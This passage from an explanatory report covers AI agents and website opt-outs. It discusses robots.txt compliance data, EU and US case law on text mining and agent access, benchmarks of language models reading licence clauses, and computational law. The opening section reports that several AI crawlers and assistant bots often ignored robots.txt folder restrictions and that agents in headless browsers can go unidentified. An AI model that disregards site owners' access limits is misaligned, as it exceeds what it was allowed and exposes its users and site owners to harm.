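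The results for AI assistants match those of one bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user needs them. It's probably the bot in the study closest to the consultant's agent. It fully obeyed the total ban, but under the folder rule it behaved much as it had with no rule. GPTBot also did much better under the total ban (100 per cent) than under the folder rule (30.5 per cent), while Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 100 per cent on both. ByteDance's Bytespider, whose owner made no promise to obey, scored 0 and 2.8 per cent on the two rules.

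Part of the problem may be that bots work from old copies of robots.txt. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file within a week. When each version lasts only two weeks, a bot that waits longer than a week to check again can spend much of its time following outdated rules. Impostors explain less of the problem. The researchers found signs that other parties were using the names of 18 bots, but these suspect visits were mostly few, such as 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name.

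Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers that don't identify themselves, did worst. Agents can use them too, and no one can tell from the logs which visits came from an agent working for a person. An agent in the user's own browser might not look like a bot.

The logs are from early 2025 and the experiment covered one site, so the exact percentages may not hold for today's bots. Creative Commons still complained of "No respect for existing tools (e.g. robots.txt)" in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from October, but gave no figures. Server logs also can't show whether a visitor read the site's prose terms. ScrapeBench, a benchmark for agents, tests this directly.

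### When an opt-out counts in the EU

A signal can change what copyright law permits even if it binds nobody as a technical standard. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work make copies of it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to extract information such as patterns and trends. Rights holders can opt out of this exception by reserving their rights, and the directive mentions "machine-readable means" of doing so for works online. A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

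These rules cover mining, which is only part of what an agent does. Pasting the chart into a sales deck is not mining, so the consultant needs permission or another exception whether or not the site has reserved its rights. If the agent copies thirty pages to extract sales figures, that might count as mining, and a valid reservation would then matter.

The leading case on the form of a reservation of rights is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION is a German non-profit that built LAION-5B, a huge dataset of links to images with their descriptions. It downloaded pictures by the photographer Robert Kneschke and used a trained model to check whether the descriptions matched them. The pictures were on a platform whose terms reserved rights in ordinary prose.

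In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided the case for LAION under the research exception alone. It added that the general exception would probably not have helped LAION, because the prose reservation might count as machine-readable now that language models can process ordinary text.

The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but it held that both exceptions applied. The court said a machine must be able to interpret the reservation, not just capture its text, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content out. It relied on the German legislature's explanation that the rule should let mining run automatically. It also noted that the platform's terms never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the wording covered it.

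The court judged the terms by the technology available when the copying took place, in the second half of 2021. Few people then had access to language models that could extract meaning from prose. In Open Future's analysis, Paul Keller therefore doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying done in 2025. Keller co-edits the AIPREF vocabulary and has long argued for shared terms, so he is conceding a point against his own position. The appeal court also allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so its reading may be overturned.

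If the Hamburg approach survives, the legal force of a prose opt-out will depend on how well machines can read it. LAION proposed a strict test, under which a program must be able to find, understand and classify the restriction without any risk of misinterpretation. A model that misread even one clause in a hundred would fail that test, so prose would never count. The court's criterion includes no error rate. A later court could decide that a good model is accurate enough, and a company that owns such a model would struggle to argue that it could not read the terms.

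Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about what form a reservation must take. Open Future describes two rulings, neither of them about AI training. A Dutch court ruled in late 2024 that a reservation must be one that automated systems can detect and process in practice, while a Danish court in October 2025 accepted a ban written in a policy page on a public website.

The European Commission could settle much of this by publishing a list of agreed opt-out protocols. It plans to do so and to review the list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright reservations. Providers that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and protocols that standards bodies have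 adopted or that stakeholders have generally agreed on. The Commission's consultation closed in January 2026. According to CCIA's article, stakeholders disagreed at the first workshop in June, and the Commission then delayed the second. In October, Creative Commons still found "No agreed standard" and proposed creating one, together with an EU registry of opt-outs.

A non-binding opinion for the judges of the EU's Court of Justice, issued in November, did not fill the gap. *Like Company v Google* concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used in its answers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers the questions about training hypothetical and so inadmissible, but he still discusses whether the mining exception covers training. The opinion has no heading on the form of a reservation. It is more relevant to what agents do after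 training, because Szpunar treats fetching an article to answer a user's query as an online use of a press publication. He adds that whether the technical copies made along the way need permission depends on the circumstances.

Data protection law may also give robots.txt some weight. In draft guidelines, the EU's data protection board tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt (reported in Rijo 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). That advice concerns personal data, so it would apply even where copyright allowed the copying.

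### Who visits a site when an agent does

In the United States, the most important ruling on agents so far concerns access to computers, not copying. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and under a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

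On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the court that decided the Glider case, lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passages. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or an organisation. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot access anything in the legal sense. The user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon through it. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

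In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court did find unauthorised access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that users had given a company their Facebook passwords, and the company kept connecting after Facebook told it to stop. The 2026 panel distinguished the two cases because, on the evidence before it, Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. It's therefore unclear how a court would treat an agent that runs on its provider's servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the provider would become the one accessing the site.

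The panel limited its holding to "access" under this Act and to the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. The ruling is also preliminary, because the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

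Users could still face claims after the ruling. If the consultant's agent visits the chart website, the consultant is probably the one accessing it. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service, so a site that bans agents in its terms can still pursue users for breach of contract. Goldman also asks whether Amazon could bring computer access claims against users. In *Power Ventures* the court said that breaking a site's terms of use is not enough by itself for such a claim, but a user who carried on after a personal warning would be in a weaker position.

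For the chart, the consultant therefore faces three separate legal questions in the United States.

| Body of law | What the site owner must show | What a ban on automated access does |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The consultant agreed to the terms, and the agent's visit broke them | It is the promise that the consultant broke |
| Computer access | A person accessed the site without authorisation | It isn't enough alone; a direct order to stop is stronger |
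| Copyright | Somebody copied protected material without permission or an exception | It does not decide whether the copying infringed |

If the consultant opens the page in person and pastes the chart in, the ban on automated access does not apply, but the copy may still infringe.

A robots.txt ban is harder to treat as a contract term, because a person using a browser normally never sees the file and so can hardly have agreed to it. An agent could read the file before every visit, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether that would count as notice to the consultant.

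Goldman argues that giving such bans more legal force would expose people to legal risk in everyday browsing unless they checked their permission to visit every site, which nobody does. But Amazon had made its objection to agents clear, and he finds no easy reason why the law should ignore it.

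## How accurately language models read licence clauses

If the legal force of a prose opt-out depends on how well machines can read it, as the Hamburg ruling implies, language models' error rates matter to courts as well as to users. Researchers test reading separately from finding a text or acting on it by giving a model the text and asking what it permits, forbids or requires. In these tests, recent models read most common clauses correctly but do worse on unusual ones. Even a small error rate per clause can add up over a whole licence.

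### Software licences, clause by clause

The most detailed test of this kind covers software licences. In *CLAUSEBENCH*, Ke, Hou and colleagues checked 634 licences from the SPDX register for 14 terms, such as distribution, commercial use, patents and giving credit. That makes 8,876 pairs of a licence and a term. For each pair, a program searched the licence for keywords (for liability, "liable" or "without any warranty", for example) and extracted the sentences that contained them. It found matching sentences for 3,396 pairs, or about five per licence.

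Each model then received only those sentences, with a definition of the term and some background on the licence. It had to choose one of five labels: CAN, MUST, MUST NOT, OPTIONAL or NOT SPECIFIED. For comparison, each model also worked from the whole licence.

| Model | Whole licence | Clause by clause | Clause by clause, relicensing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 86.2% | 93.3% | 48.8% |
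| Qwen 72B | 58.5% | 90.8% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Large | 53.1% | 90.3% | 27.9% |
| Mixtral | 69.7% | 87.3% | 14.0% |

Working clause by clause helped all four models overall. The relative gain ranged from 8 per cent for DeepSeek to 70 per cent for Mistral Large, although Ke and colleagues describe it as about 50 per cent for all four. The 99.83 per cent accuracy they highlight is DeepSeek's score for distribution alone. Patent terms were hard for every model (61 to 82 per cent), and relicensing was harder still. On relicensing, two of the models did better with the whole licence, and Mixtral's score fell from 76.7 to 14.0 per cent when it saw only the extracted sentences. These figures are rough because only 43 licences had a relevant passage, but the right to relicense often depends on several clauses together, which may explain why seeing the whole licence helped.

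The method also misses any passage that grants a right without using one of the keywords. Such a passage isn't given to the model, and the benchmark doesn't count the omission as an error. The scores of around 90 per cent therefore measure how well a model reads relevant sentences that have already been found for it.

### Dataset licences and commercial contracts

Dataset licences are less standardised than software licences. Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected 37,204 dataset licences from ten hosting platforms for *LicenseGPT* (2025) and kept 500 after removing duplicates and unreadable or expired texts. Four intellectual property lawyers labelled each licence as allowing commercial use, forbidding it or leaving it unclear. The researchers then fine-tuned LawGPT, a small legal model, on these labels and called the result LicenseGPT.

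LicenseGPT agreed with the lawyers on 64.3 per cent of licences. The best general model, Qwen-1.5, reached 59.7 per cent, and ChatGPT-4 reached 18.1 per cent. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33 per cent, so ChatGPT-4's result probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the scoring as well as poor reading. ChatGPT-4's answers were still the closest to the lawyers' on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but such measures can be misleading for legal texts, where one "not" reverses the answer.

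Some wrong answers left out the main point. The researchers asked several models whether a commercial project could use a dataset under the same licence as the consultant's photograph. That licence doesn't allow commercial use. LawGPT, before the extra training, mentioned unspecified restrictions and a possible need to give credit. Qwen-1.5 said that commercial use "may be restricted".

In a trial with ten further licences, lawyers who used LicenseGPT took six seconds per licence instead of 108 and reached the same conclusions as lawyers who worked without it. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because a tool that is right 64.3 per cent of the time would get ten licences in a row right only about 1 per cent of the time. Either these ten were unusually easy, or the lawyers corrected the tool's mistakes within six seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a licence.

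With commercial contracts, the model also has to find the relevant clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models 102 real contracts, the longest about 300,000 characters, and asked up to 41 questions about each, such as which country's law applies. The model had to quote the sentences that answered the question or reply "no related clause". GPT-4.1 mini did best, with an F1 score of 0.644. Models got no credit for quoting only part of a passage that trained law students had marked as the answer, so the scores understate how often models found the right place.

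GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 on simple questions such as the governing law, but close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property, which are rarer clauses and can be very expensive to miss. Models also replied "no related clause" when there was one. GPT-4.1 made this mistake at a rate of 7 per cent, and a compressed version of Qwen3 at 31 per cent. An agent relying on such a reply would proceed as if no rule existed. The small model Gemma 3 4B never made this mistake, but its F1 score was only 0.188 because so many of the passages it returned were irrelevant or incomplete.

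### Results for 2026 models

The standard collection of legal tests for language models is *LegalBench* (2023), which has 162 tasks in six categories. Many have little to do with reading permissions. In one, the model must decide whether a court was applying the "plain meaning" rule, under which judges give a statute's words their ordinary sense. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56 per cent, and the next two models were within 0.3 points. These scores are averages, which can hide large differences between tasks.

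*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports results for nine tasks. In six of them, the model answers one question about a short text, such as whether a contract clause stops one party from suing the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 84 and 100 per cent on all six. The researchers work for a company that sells an alternative to reading texts with language models, so they had no reason to overstate these models' accuracy.

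Models had more difficulty with exceptions to exceptions. Simpson and colleagues invented a law on certifying spacecraft, with rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly and rejected an eligible applicant in the other seven. Prompting the model to check each exemption separately reduced these wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. Licences contain similar chains, though usually shorter ones. The photograph's licence, for example, has a grace period for fixing a breach.

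The most recent evidence on software licences comes from Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 to compare 93 licences two at a time and say which was more permissive. The models agreed with one another on 91 to 94 per cent of the 4,278 pairs. When the researchers gave popular licences more weight, agreement rose to about 99 per cent. This doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake. Agreement may be higher for popular licences because they, and people's explanations of them, appeared many times in the models' training data. The researchers suggest another possible reason, that the most widely used licences may also be the clearest.

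### From single clauses to whole licences

A good score per clause can go with a poor score per licence. LiAgent, a licence analysis tool described in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), checks each licence for 23 terms. Suppose that a model reads each term correctly 98 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one term makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The probability that it reads all 23 correctly is then:

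0.98²³ ≈ 0.63

More than a third of the licences would contain at least one error. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies and shorter lists of terms.

| Accuracy per term | All of 3 terms right | All of 5 terms right | All of 23 terms right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 9% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 31% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 79% |

A model would need to be about 99.8 per cent accurate on each of the 23 terms to get 95 per cent of licences completely right. An agent often needs to read only a few of those terms correctly. It needs only the term on commercial use to decide whether the photograph can go into the sales deck. For the free neighbourhood talk, it needs perhaps three: sharing, commercial use and credit. A company that wants a full record of every licence in its software needs all 23.

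The figure of 63 per cent assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. At 98 per cent accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.46 errors per licence. If no licence contained more than one error, 54 per cent of licences would be completely right, but if the errors all fell in the same few licences, 98 per cent would be. So 63 per cent is closer to the worst case than to the best.

Errors probably cluster in unusual documents. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid one term in each of 119 commercial contracts and asked six models to choose the right one. All six were correct on 87 contracts, so every error fell in the other 32. The models did worst on individually negotiated terms, with 61 per cent correct for indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Although the study tested how well models predict hidden terms rather than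 how well they read visible ones, a model that tends to predict standard wording could also overlook a departure from it. Models may therefore be more likely to misread terms a photographer has written than a Creative Commons licence.

Errors can also cluster in one term, which lowers accuracy on whole licences. A model that always got relicensing wrong but read the other 22 terms correctly would be 96 per cent accurate per term and would never get a complete licence right. Ke and colleagues' results for relicensing show that this pattern is realistic.

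An F1 score cannot replace the 98 per cent in the formula. The formula uses the probability that the model handles a term correctly, whether or not the licence contains that term. F1 doesn't count cases in which the model correctly reports that a term is absent. In the following invented example, two models each check 1,000 terms and have the same F1 score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms actually present | 200 | 500 |
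| Found | 180 | 450 |
| Missed | 20 | 50 |
| Wrongly reported as present | 20 | 50 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy per term | 96% | 90% |
| All of 23 terms right, if errors are independent | 39% | 9% |

LiAgent's published results are F1 scores, so readers can't tell from them how many licences it would get completely right. ContractEval's results have the same limitation, and its strict rule on quotations complicates them further.

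### Does rewording the question change the answer?

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 short insurance disputes to test whether models read a clause the same way however the question is phrased. In one example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a garden. The researchers asked in nine ways whether the insurance covered the loss, including "yes or no?", "no or yes?" and "do you disagree with the statement that he is covered?".

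One study gave 15 models nine versions of each of 138 disputes. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. However, most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and one differing answer was enough to rule out a combination. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least seven versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some versions contained double negatives, which people also find hard. Four versions produced two thirds of the outlying answers, but even without those four, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

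The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 matched the majority in 83 per cent of disputes with the best wording and a cut-off between yes and no chosen using the human answers. A program that always answered "covered" would have matched it in 61 per cent. One of GPT-4's clearest errors concerned a policy that covered damage from a "flow of water". A sculptor's bathtub cracked, and the paint in it leaked through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people chose it.

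Purushothama and colleagues conclude that judges should not ask a language model what a word ordinarily means, as one American federal judge has done. They also report a study by Martínez, who found almost the same figure but drew the opposite conclusion. Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes that American courts had already decided, and it agreed with laypeople 83 per cent of the time when a clear majority of them shared a view. But the judges and lawyers in that study also differed from laypeople, and Martínez concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as the courts do. The disagreement is therefore about what a model should be compared with. For Purushothama and colleagues, a tool that is wrong one time in six is useless to a judge. The consultant would otherwise probably glance at the terms or not read them at all, so an agent with the same error rate could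 still be an improvement.

Newer models' answers change less with wording. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which Purushothama and colleagues also describe, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still did not track people's judgements well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes similar results from more recent experiments, in which the leading models depended less on framing than small ones did but sometimes answered yes-or-no questions implausibly.

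The form of the prompt can still greatly affect accuracy. Simpson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the LegalBench task on promises not to sue, using the standard prompt with its worked examples. The model answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses and scored 53.9 per cent on the scored part of the test. Without the examples, it scored 92.9 per cent on the same clauses. LicenseGPT's agreement with the lawyers ranged from 4.8 to 64.3 per cent depending on its instructions, and its published score comes from the best of 18 combinations of prompts.

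A model can also be consistently wrong. Simpson and colleagues reran the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. An agent that checked its reading by asking the same model again would only have become more confident in a wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the whole test in April, the error rate had fallen from 10 to 1.5 per cent, although the model's name had not changed. The rate could rise in the same way, and a company relying on an old test result would not notice.

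### Misread clauses, vague clauses and missing facts

Only some wrong or disputed answers come from a model misreading the text. The BSD Zero Clause License rules out holding the author liable, but in an example from Ke and colleagues, a model labelled this term "optional". A better model or an independent second reading can fix this kind of error because the text is clear.

Other clauses are so vague that experts could reasonably disagree about them. The terms of CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images for training models, ask users to cite a technical report but don't mention commercial use. The lawyers in Tan and colleagues' study labelled them "unclear". A model can't resolve this by reading the terms more accurately, so the agent has to ask the rights holder or choose a different dataset.

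In a third group of cases, the clause is clear, but the answer depends on facts that are not in it. The agent can't learn from the photograph's licence that the consultant hopes to win a client with the deck, so it has to ask or work this out from the task. Oderinwale and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they had Claude Opus 4.6 check about 840 licences for 13 features. For 220 of the licences, the text alone did not settle whether the code could be combined with GPL code, which also depends on the GPL's terms.

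Most benchmarks count all of these as the same kind of error, and some answer keys also put different cases under one label. In Ke and colleagues' key, NOT SPECIFIED covers both terms that a licence leaves out and terms that it states unclearly. An agent should treat the two differently, because it can look up the legal default for a missing term but may have to ask someone about an unclear one.

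Tan and colleagues' answer key is better in this respect, because a model gets credit for recognising that a licence is unclear. But the four lawyers labelled the licences separately before agreeing on final labels in a meeting, and the paper gives only the final labels, so it doesn't show how often the lawyers initially agreed. LicenseGPT's score of 64.3 per cent would be close to expert level if any two of the lawyers had initially agreed on 70 per cent of licences, but poor if they had agreed on 95 per cent.

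Errors in an answer key also limit how precisely a test can measure a model's accuracy. Ke and colleagues tested four models against a key that two of them, DeepSeek and Mistral Large, had drafted. People reviewed all 275 cases in which those two models disagreed. They also checked a sample of 156 of the 3,121 cases in which the models agreed, and found three mistakes. At that rate, the unchecked cases would contain almost 60 more mistakes, each recorded in the key as the correct answer. With about 2 per cent of its labels wrong, the key could not confirm that a model reads 98 per cent of terms correctly.

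When people disagree about a clause, an answer key can record how many chose each answer, as the insurance data does. Researchers can then tell whether a model contradicted nearly everyone or sided with a minority of 45 per cent. But the key still measures only opinion, and a court could side with the minority. Nobody knows which reading is legally correct until a court has ruled on the clause.

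## What computational law learned from turning law into code

Anyone who turns a legal text into code has to choose an interpretation of it, usually long before a court has ruled. Researchers in computational law, the study of legal rules that a computer can apply, have been encoding statutes for more than forty years. This has worked best for tax and benefits law, and the reasons help show which licence terms are worth encoding.

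### A citizenship law as a program

The best-known early attempt came from Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom since it came into force on 1 January 1983. As a rule, slightly simplified, it looks like this:

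```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1) if
    X was born in the UK on D, and
    D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
    Z is a parent of X, and
    Z is a citizen on D or Z is settled in the UK on D
```

Prolog works backwards from a question to the facts it needs. When a user asked whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program requested his date and place of birth, his father's name and then details about the father. It answered that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). The user could ask why the program needed a fact or how it had reached its conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had used.

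Fariba Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. It took a lot of trial and error because later sections kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. Under section 50, for example, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. A man can therefore become a parent under the Act years after his child's birth. The team had to add a date to the definition of a parent and revise every rule that used it. By December 1983 a small computer was running about 150 of the roughly 500 rules.

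Abandoned babies caused a harder problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats any statement that it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple encoding therefore concludes that neither qualifies and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act requires. The team let the program reject a baby on this ground only after someone had identified both parents, and had it ask the user about the parents' status. They admitted that this was "not entirely satisfactory".

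The same mistake is easy to make with licences. An agent that finds no licence beside a picture can't conclude that none exists.

The encoding also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies the baby's parents and neither qualifies, the reason for the baby's citizenship disappears, but the Act contains no provision for this. Sergot and colleagues thought legislators could use such programs to test a draft law before passing it. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar point when the team showed them the program.

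### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

The Act does not define some of its conditions, such as being "of good character". The program treated these conditions as met and attached them to its answer. For example, it might report that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character, which left someone else to judge his character.

In 1958, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why such judgements are unavoidable, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and nobody can write a definition that settles every future case. Hart called this the open texture of language. In a reply the same year, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a group that wanted to mount a working Second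 World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but banning it may not serve the rule's purpose. Fuller argued that even apparently clear cases depend on what the rule is for.

Open texture affects even words that look much more precise than "good character", such as "newborn". A baby found a day after birth is a newborn, but it is unclear whether one found after five weeks is. Whichever answer the user enters, the program will apply the rest of section 1(2) correctly.

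Philip Leith, an early critic, rejected logic programming in law altogether. He argued that a statute doesn't contain clear rules for a program to extract, because judges, lawyers and officials give rules their meaning when they apply them. On this view, Sergot and colleagues had encoded the text of a statute but not the law itself.

They had claimed less than Leith's criticism suggests. They wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and said that simulating legal reasoning was a much harder problem. They had also chosen an unusually easy law, which was largely self-contained and so new that no court had yet interpreted it. Leith's objection is strongest for disputes in which each side has a lawyer and a plausible reading. It matters less to an office that handles thousands of routine applications, most of which the rule clearly covers. The word "commercial" in a photographer's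 licence produces both clear and doubtful cases. Printing the picture on a product for sale is clearly commercial, but showing it at a free talk where the speaker hands out business cards may or may not be.

### Why tax and benefit rules suit code

Much of tax law describes a calculation. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for such laws. Legislators usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many paragraphs later. Most programming languages encourage the reverse order, with special cases first, so a programmer has to rearrange the law and can easily lose an exception. In Catala, programmers can keep the law's order and write the code for each paragraph directly below it.

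One example is section 121 of the US tax code, which generally lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The limit rises to $500,000 for a married couple filing together if at least one of them meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the tax break on another sale in the previous two years.

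Catala represents such rules in a form of default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. A default has this form:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | a :− c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, a is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program checks the exceptions first.

| Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|
| None | c if condition a holds, otherwise no result |
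| Exactly one | The result of that exception |
| Two or more | The program stops and reports a conflict |

If A stands for the three conditions on married couples, the limit is:

limit = ⟨ ⟨ | A :− $500,000 ⟩ | true :− $250,000 ⟩

A single person who qualifies and makes a $400,000 profit pays tax on $150,000 of it, because no exception applies. A couple that meets all three conditions pays no tax on the same profit. (The formula leaves out a separate rule for other couples.) An exception can have its own exceptions. If a programmer enters the $500,000 limit as a second general rule instead of an exception, Catala stops when both rules apply, because it has no basis for choosing between them.

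The photograph's licence fits the same pattern. Copyright forbids copying the picture, the licence permits it, a breach ends the permission, and fixing the breach within the grace period restores it. Default logic can express this chain easily, but deciding whether a particular use broke the terms is difficult.

Section 121 contains few such difficulties, partly because the tax authorities have settled many doubtful points. The statute doesn't define "2 years", but a regulation treats a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the programmer can write 730 days. Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer encode a law together, because even one sentence can depend on several unstated assumptions. They also encoded the French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. They proved that Catala translates its core constructs correctly into another programming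 language. As with Cedar, such a proof doesn't rule out a misreading of the law.

As the software that computes France's income tax aged, only a handful of experts could maintain it. It consisted of some 80,000 lines in a language the tax authority had designed in 1990, plus 6,000 lines handwritten in C, a general programming language. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes Mlang, a replacement for the authority's old compiler, the program that turns its tax rules into something a computer can run. Mlang's developers checked it against the authority's private test cases, and the authority had begun moving to it when the paper appeared.

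Most people who encode a legal text don't have test cases like those. An official body had already decided the right answers, so the developers could compare results and investigate every difference. Nobody has published an equivalent official set for the Creative Commons licences.

Numerical rules can still go badly wrong. The French military's pay depended on 174 bonuses and supplements. The contractors who built its payroll system were cut off from the people who understood the rules, and the state eventually scrapped the system. According to Merigoux and colleagues, some military spouses received three cents. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong Covid relief payment, or none, because of faulty software. People could at least notice these errors, because they knew roughly how much money to expect.

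*Programming Languages and Law* (2022), a research agenda for the field, argues that much of the benefit of encoding law is a deeper understanding of it. The examples of family benefits and abandoned babies both support this. Someone drafting a licence could likewise understand it better by trying to encode it before publishing it, even if nobody ran the code.

### Three coders, one copyright act

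Governments have taken up these ideas under the name Rules as Code. Some projects convert existing laws into code, while others draft the legal text and the code together. Converting an existing law raises the question of whether two competent people would produce the same code.

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants separately encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, each encoded four exceptions that allow fair use of a work for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the basic statements they would need, such as "is a computer program". They then separately encoded three other sections.

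The researchers measured how many basic statements and complete rules each pair of coders shared. They repeated the comparison after tidying the code, for instance by correcting the format of names and removing words such as "the".

| | Basic statements in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2, as written | 57.6% | 1.0% |
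| Week 2, after tidying | 84.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on names probably helped a lot, but the weeks aren't strictly comparable because the coders worked on different sections. With only three coders, the percentages are also rough.

The figures exaggerate how far the coders disagreed about the law, because they measure whether the coders wrote identical text. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two and always get the same answers. One coder handled the phrase "other than a computer program" with a single "not", while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a line giving the exception priority, and both versions were valid. Running all three encodings on the same disputes and counting the different answers would be more informative, but Witt and colleagues did only preliminary testing against decided cases.

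Some differences could change a legal result. The Act allows fair dealing for "research or study". One coder treated the phrase as a single purpose, and another split it into several statements. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so treating them as a single purpose could lose a distinction that mattered in law.

The same section lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, which makes considering them a duty. Two coders recorded them as duties and the third recorded them as plain facts. In the rules the paper prints, only one coder includes how much of the work someone copied, although the others may have covered it elsewhere.

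The coders marked vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgement", with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. This is honest, but it leaves the decision to whoever uses the code. Australian courts can't settle the meaning in advance, because the constitution limits them to actual disputes. A copyright coder may therefore have to wait until somebody is sued, whereas a tax office can publish its interpretation before anyone files a return.

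Witt and colleagues conclude that code suits prescriptive, self-contained rules. They also warn against rewriting every law to fit code, because legislators sometimes choose vague words so that courts can apply them to new situations. Creative Commons gives much the same reason for defining NonCommercial by a principle.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

A programmer can also get clear rules wrong without noticing. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to build a tool that would tell people whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The teams worked from a short extract of the US Bankruptcy Code, under which bankruptcy does not cancel certain debts, including debts for fraud, child support and most student loans.

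Part of the task was clear because courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so a person's medical bills can be cancelled while their child support remains. The rule for student loans was vague. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", but American courts use two different tests for this, one more lenient than the other.

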